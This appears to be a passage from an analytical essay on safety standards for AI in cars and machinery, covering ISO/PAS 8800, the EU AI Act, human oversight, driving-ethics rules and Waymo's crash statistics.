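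The car industry moved faster. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, came out in December 2024, three years after its working group first met. According to Schoitsch's 2022 report, AI4CSM partners contributed to seven of the nine sub-teams. A separate document, ISO/TS 5083, covers matters specific to automated driving.

Wolny and colleagues report that ISO/PAS 8800 also reflects results from KI Absicherung, a German research project with leading car industry companies. Research has therefore influenced a standard roughly as Schoitsch hoped, though this does not show what AutoDrive itself contributed.

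ISO/PAS 8800 makes the safety argument its central product. Wolny and colleagues found that it has no such role in TR 5469 or TS 22440. A supplier that sold the same person detector to a car manufacturer and a saw manufacturer might therefore have to prepare two different sets of evidence. Wolny and colleagues consider safety arguments the best available approach for AI but acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence of their value.

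The European standards for the AI Act have a different legal role. The Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, and the European Commission has asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to supply the technical detail on topics including risk management, data quality, human oversight and robustness. Manufacturers do not have to follow these "harmonised" standards, but those who do can presume they meet the corresponding legal requirements. In 2025 the Commission's parallel request for standards under the Machinery Regulation was still a draft. The AI Act standards matter more for the saw than for the emergency brake, because the Act leaves cars largely to vehicle-approval law.

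As Wolny and colleagues read the two laws, the frozen detector on the saw is high-risk under the AI Act if it is a safety component and a third party has to assess it. A third party may have to assess it if no harmonised standard covers the product, so the same detector could move into a lower risk category once a committee finishes such a standard. Wolny and colleagues also point out that the lawmakers never explained why a system that meets all the requirements should count as safe.

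### Sector standards or general ones

Standards writers disagree about whether to extend the existing standards for each industry or write general ones for AI. In *Current Challenges of AI Standardisation in the Digitising Industry*, Vermesan, Coppola and colleagues expect most safety standards to incorporate AI at least partly, until they become too complex to use. They argue that committees will then have to write new ones.

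The case for extending sector standards is that acceptable performance depends on the use. A detector beside a saw works in one room with known lighting and trained staff, while a detector in a car must handle children, snow and other traffic. A general standard cannot set one sensible error rate for both. Sector committees can also proceed cautiously. For example, a draft AI amendment to the railway software standard, described in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, focuses on software that is not safety-critical and on using AI to help developers with tasks such as choosing which tests to run first.

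The case for general standards is that industries share many of the same problems. Training data can leak into a test set in any industry, so railway and machinery committees have little reason to write separate rules against it. Small industries may also lack the experts to write such rules.

The arrangement now taking shape combines the two, since TS 22440 is a general document for use alongside existing safety standards. This seems sensible, as long as the general part covers methods and each sector decides how much risk is acceptable. The arrangement also keeps hazard analysis, SILs and ASILs. Committees have largely taken Schoitsch's 2018 advice if he meant that the old system needed substantial additions for AI, but not if he meant that they should replace it.

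Schoitsch took no side in the dispute in either his 2018 paper or his 2022 report. In 2022 he wrote that a main concern was to avoid duplicated work or contradictions between standards, and that the groups had so far avoided critical overlap. He described the general AI committee as a source of guidance for the sector committees, which would standardise their own applications. This suggests that he saw the two kinds of standard as complementary, but he did not say which should prevail if they conflicted.

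## Human control, ethics and public acceptance

Engineers can follow a standard to test a pedestrian detector, but somebody still has to decide whether the car may drive without a person ready to take over. In 2018, Schoitsch wrote that the uncertain dependability of machine decisions was "a major obstacle to implementation of fully autonomous systems without human control".

Read literally, this describes why engineers cannot yet remove the human, an obstacle that would disappear if they could show that the decisions were dependable. Schoitsch's demands concern society more than the control of individual vehicles. In the same paper he called for European and international legislation to control the effects of automation on people's lives. In 2021 he warned that autonomous systems might one day take control of those lives, which he saw as a risk to democracy and human rights. He did not ask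 for a person to approve each decision. The 2018 paper lists a European Parliament resolution calling for robot "kill switches", but he does not say whether he supports it.

The AI4CSM report of December 2022 comes closer to a set of requirements. Schoitsch drafted it and was its contact person, but much of the content came from project partners, so it is not purely his own view. Its key requirement, which it calls essential for public acceptance, is that automated mobility must not harm ethical, environmental or social interests, or endanger safety, security and privacy. For the city-traffic work, which included a robotaxi, the ethical concerns were protecting pedestrians and cyclists, letting people choose the driving mode, preserving privacy and scheduling fleets fairly. However, the annex contains only two formal requirements, on evaluating environmental results and taking part in standards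 work, and neither requires human oversight.

Keeping a human in control can create its own ethical problems, as with one of the project's planned test cars. The car was to drive itself in some conditions and ask the driver to take over in others. The partners planned to use cameras, wearable sensors and a pressure-sensitive seat to check whether the driver was ready. The report raises concerns about privacy and about distracting the driver with too much information.

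Schoitsch wrote in "Machine Ethics" that public acceptance depends on trust, and that this is an ethical issue as well as a technical one. His 2018 paper supports this with the example of a car that stops for anyone who steps in front of it. The car meets a safety requirement, but a British study he cites warned that robbers could exploit this behavior. A human driver might drive on to escape. Making the car stop more reliably would not reassure a passenger who fears being robbed.

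Professional operators have reservations too. Schmitz (2025) found that participants in a study of autonomous maritime systems saw the benefits of autonomy but wanted to keep human oversight, particularly in ethically or operationally uncertain situations. This finding does not show whether their oversight would prevent accidents.

### Three groups of risky systems

In 2020, Schoitsch divided risky autonomous systems into three groups:

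- technical systems that make decisions in "no win" hazards, such as cars in traffic and robots that work beside people
- decision support in government, courts or recruitment, which may treat people unfairly
- systems open to deliberate misuse, because they can supply information that nobody can prove true or false and so influence elections, public opinion or legal processes.

Human control would have to work differently in each group. When a car is about to crash, there is no time for a person to make the decision. An official can review a recommendation but may simply accept it. In 2021 Schoitsch gave the example, taken from newsletters, of a public employment service whose algorithm passed over older women without anyone checking their individual qualifications. In deliberate misuse, the person in control intends the harm, so closer supervision by the user would not help.

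The description of the first group is too narrow for cars. Missing a pedestrian on an empty road is a detection error, not a moral dilemma, and engineers need better evidence about how often such errors happen, whatever their view of dilemmas.

In 2018, Schoitsch listed three ideas for handling true no-win situations. He wrote that each had drawbacks but did not explain what they were. Engineers could copy average human behaviour, but average drivers speed and look at their phones. They could give priority to the passengers or to vulnerable people outside, but either choice puts somebody else at greater risk. Lawmakers could make the programmer liable, but that would not settle what the car should do.

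### Asimov's laws and the certification of ethics

Schoitsch used Isaac Asimov's fictional 1942 laws of robotics to explain his doubts about universal rules. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey humans and the Third Law requires it to protect itself, in both cases unless this conflicts with a higher law.

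If a self-driving car can avoid a child only by hitting a cyclist, it breaks Asimov's First Law whatever it does. A robotic surgeon has to cut a patient to prevent a greater harm, so it must decide which risk is acceptable. Asimov later added a "Zeroth Law", which ranks protecting humanity above the other laws, but a robot following it might have to harm one person for the sake of everyone else. Schoitsch also asked who counts as a human being, since the perpetrators of genocides have denied that status to their victims. He concluded that people should look at the humans behind the robots.

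His examples come from fiction, but the argument applies to any set of absolute prohibitions when every available action breaks one of them. It does not rule out more modest rules such as "damage property rather than injure a person", which is useful even though it cannot settle a choice between two people.

He also reported on discussions in the ISO and IEC groups working on trustworthiness, where participants found that cultures and national legal systems define even individual human rights differently. Governments can still agree on a text despite such differences, as UNESCO's member states did when they adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021. Schoitsch suggested starting with "easier" issues within one's own cultural environment.

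A certifier therefore needs a more specific criterion than "ethical". The engineering association IEEE has proposed a certificate for "ethically aligned design". Schoitsch quotes its ultimate goal, eudaimonia, Aristotle's term for human well-being, but nobody has defined a pass mark for that. An assessor can check whether a detector misses some groups of pedestrians too much more often than others, once somebody has decided how large a difference is acceptable.

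An assessor can also check whether a company followed a procedure, such as the checklist by Ghafourian and colleagues, which has five questions for the start of an industrial project. One is whether the project enables or expands monitoring of employees' performance and behaviour. If the answer to any question is yes, the company must involve the works council, which represents employees. This leaves the ethical judgement to people who know the workplace, though a company can follow the procedure and still make a bad decision.

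Experience in Europe suggests that shared principles are possible but not sufficient. Bayerl et al. (2026), in *Operational ethics guidelines on use cases related to human behaviour and cognition*, worked out 12 principles for six European uses of AI. The principles largely matched the EU's existing assessment list for trustworthy AI, but the emphasis varied with the use. Because all six uses were European, they do not test Schoitsch's point about differences between cultures.

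Another option is to leave ethics to the operator. *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Systems*, an article in a military ethics journal, reports that developers considered it unfeasible to implement human morality in a machine. This led to a discussion of how much autonomy to allow, so that operators could apply their own ethics to the whole operation. This division of labour is reasonable if the operator has enough time and information.

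### The German commission's rules

Schoitsch's main source on the ethics of driving was a list of 20 rules that an ethics commission of the German transport ministry published in June 2017. He reproduced the list in 2019.

The central rule is that authorities may license automated driving only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving, which the commission calls "a positive balance of risks". If the balance is clearly positive, unavoidable remaining risks are no reason to keep the cars off the road.

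The rule, as Schoitsch summarises it, doesn't specify which human drivers to compare with. The average includes people who are drunk or half asleep, so a car could beat it and still be worse than a careful driver with a modern emergency brake. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" better than nothing but an "unlivable standard". The commission partly anticipated this objection, since its stated aim is to keep reducing harm until there is none.

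Total deaths can also fall while some people face more risk. If automated cars prevented 100 deaths among their passengers and caused 20 more among pedestrians, 80 fewer people would die, but pedestrians would be worse off. Under another rule, those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people. The commission wrote it for unavoidable accidents, but the same reasoning would count against this trade-off.

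The commission also rejected abrupt handovers to the driver. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in the ten seconds a driver might need to put down a book and understand the traffic. Under the rule, engineers should adapt the system to the way people communicate, rather than the reverse.

The rules allow cars to keep learning on the road only if this makes them safer and they meet the safety requirements for any function that affects control of the vehicle. But Schoitsch doubts that existing procedures can show that a learned component meets such requirements. A detector that developers freeze before sale seems to fall outside this rule, but the requirement for a positive balance of risks still applies.

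These rules do not require human control in every situation. In an emergency the car must reach a safe condition without human help, and introducing automation may even be an ethical duty if it would prevent enough harm. The commission objected to forcing people to use fully automated transport. It concluded that nobody can standardise decisions in genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between two lives, or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question. It prohibited any distinction by age, gender or physical condition.

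### Drivers and supervisors

The 1968 Vienna Convention requires every moving vehicle to have a driver in control. In 2018 Schoitsch wrote that this was "of course" no longer true, citing a 2014 amendment, but his claim was premature. The amendment allowed assistance systems that meet international technical rules or that the driver can override, but it still required a driver to be present. A further amendment in July 2022 first allowed an automated system to satisfy the requirement for a driver, subject to national law. The United States is not a party to the convention.

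In 2019 Schoitsch wrote that the best automation in practical use was at levels 2 to 3 on the scale of the engineering society SAE. At level 2 the driver has to watch the road constantly, while at level 3 the driver can stop watching but must take over on request. Test vehicles said to reach higher levels, he wrote, still needed a trained driver as a fallback. A year later, Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix. Its cars are at level 4, so they do all the driving, but only under certain conditions. His description still fits most private cars. Level 3 is very rare, and level 5, driving anywhere without a human, does not exist.

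Human supervisors can miss an automated system's errors, even fatal ones. IIHS, a US research institute funded by insurers, reports in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the monotony of supervising level 2 systems can make drivers less attentive, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Neither this case nor the institute's warning shows how often supervisors miss such errors.

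The problem may get worse as the automation improves. Suppose a car makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the supervisor catches nine errors in ten. Together they fail once in 10,000 hours. Engineers then make the car ten times more reliable, but the supervisor, who now has almost nothing to do, catches only five errors in ten. Together they now fail once in 20,000 hours, so making the car ten times more reliable has only halved the failure rate.

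Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs enough power to change the outcome, suitable access to information about the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A safety driver has a brake pedal but may not know that the car has failed to detect a cyclist. After three uneventful hours, the driver's self-control may also be weak. Sterz and colleagues also report the criticism that oversight can serve merely to legitimise imperfect systems.

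Albrecht, Braun and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, go further and conclude that technical and conceptual barriers rule out such control in some applications. Underwater vehicles are a plausible case, since radio signals barely travel through seawater. Requiring human control in such cases may in effect prohibit the system.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In the summer of 2025, experts at a seminar reported by idw, a German science news service, were still discussing what makes such oversight effective. If Schoitsch's "human control" means a person watching the machine, developers need evidence that this person catches errors, just as they need evidence that the machine works.

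### What Waymo's crash record shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the company calculated its cars had been involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison includes crashes that were the other driver's fault.

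Waymo made this comparison itself, but IIHS reached a similar result from an earlier and smaller sample. Its researchers used crash reports that companies filed with the US road safety agency from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and minor incidents, which human drivers often don't report, and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Human drivers would have had about 203 crashes over the same distance. Chance would rarely move a count of 64 by more than about 16, so it cannot explain the gap. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

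Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The study relied on mileage that Waymo disclosed voluntarily. Other companies do not publish theirs, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

This is good evidence that Waymo's cars met the German commission's test for injury crashes on the roads where the company chose to run them. It also counts against any general claim that fully autonomous driving must wait until engineers can predict the behaviour of neural networks. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. American traffic causes slightly more than one death per 100 million miles, so at that rate Waymo's distance would have led to about three deaths, too few for a reliable comparison. The miles also come from many versions of the software, and a good average does not establish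 that the latest version is safe in every situation.

California's regulators acted on such a weakness on 11 November 2026, when they barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard" after several had entered a construction closure. Kenney (2026), in *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*, also mentions a Waymo car that tried to get around highway patrol cars while they were holding back traffic. Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide and said there had been no collisions or injuries. A count of injury crashes would therefore not have revealed the problem.

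The service continued on city streets, with more than half a million rides a week. That is considerable acceptance among passengers, but pedestrians and road workers never chose to take part. Barring the cars from freeways was also a form of human control, and it fits Schoitsch's call for legislation better than a supervisor in the driver's seat would. The German rules likewise make the state responsible for licensing and monitoring automated cars. But an authority can usually act only after it learns of a failure, and the cars had already driven into the closure when they were barred.
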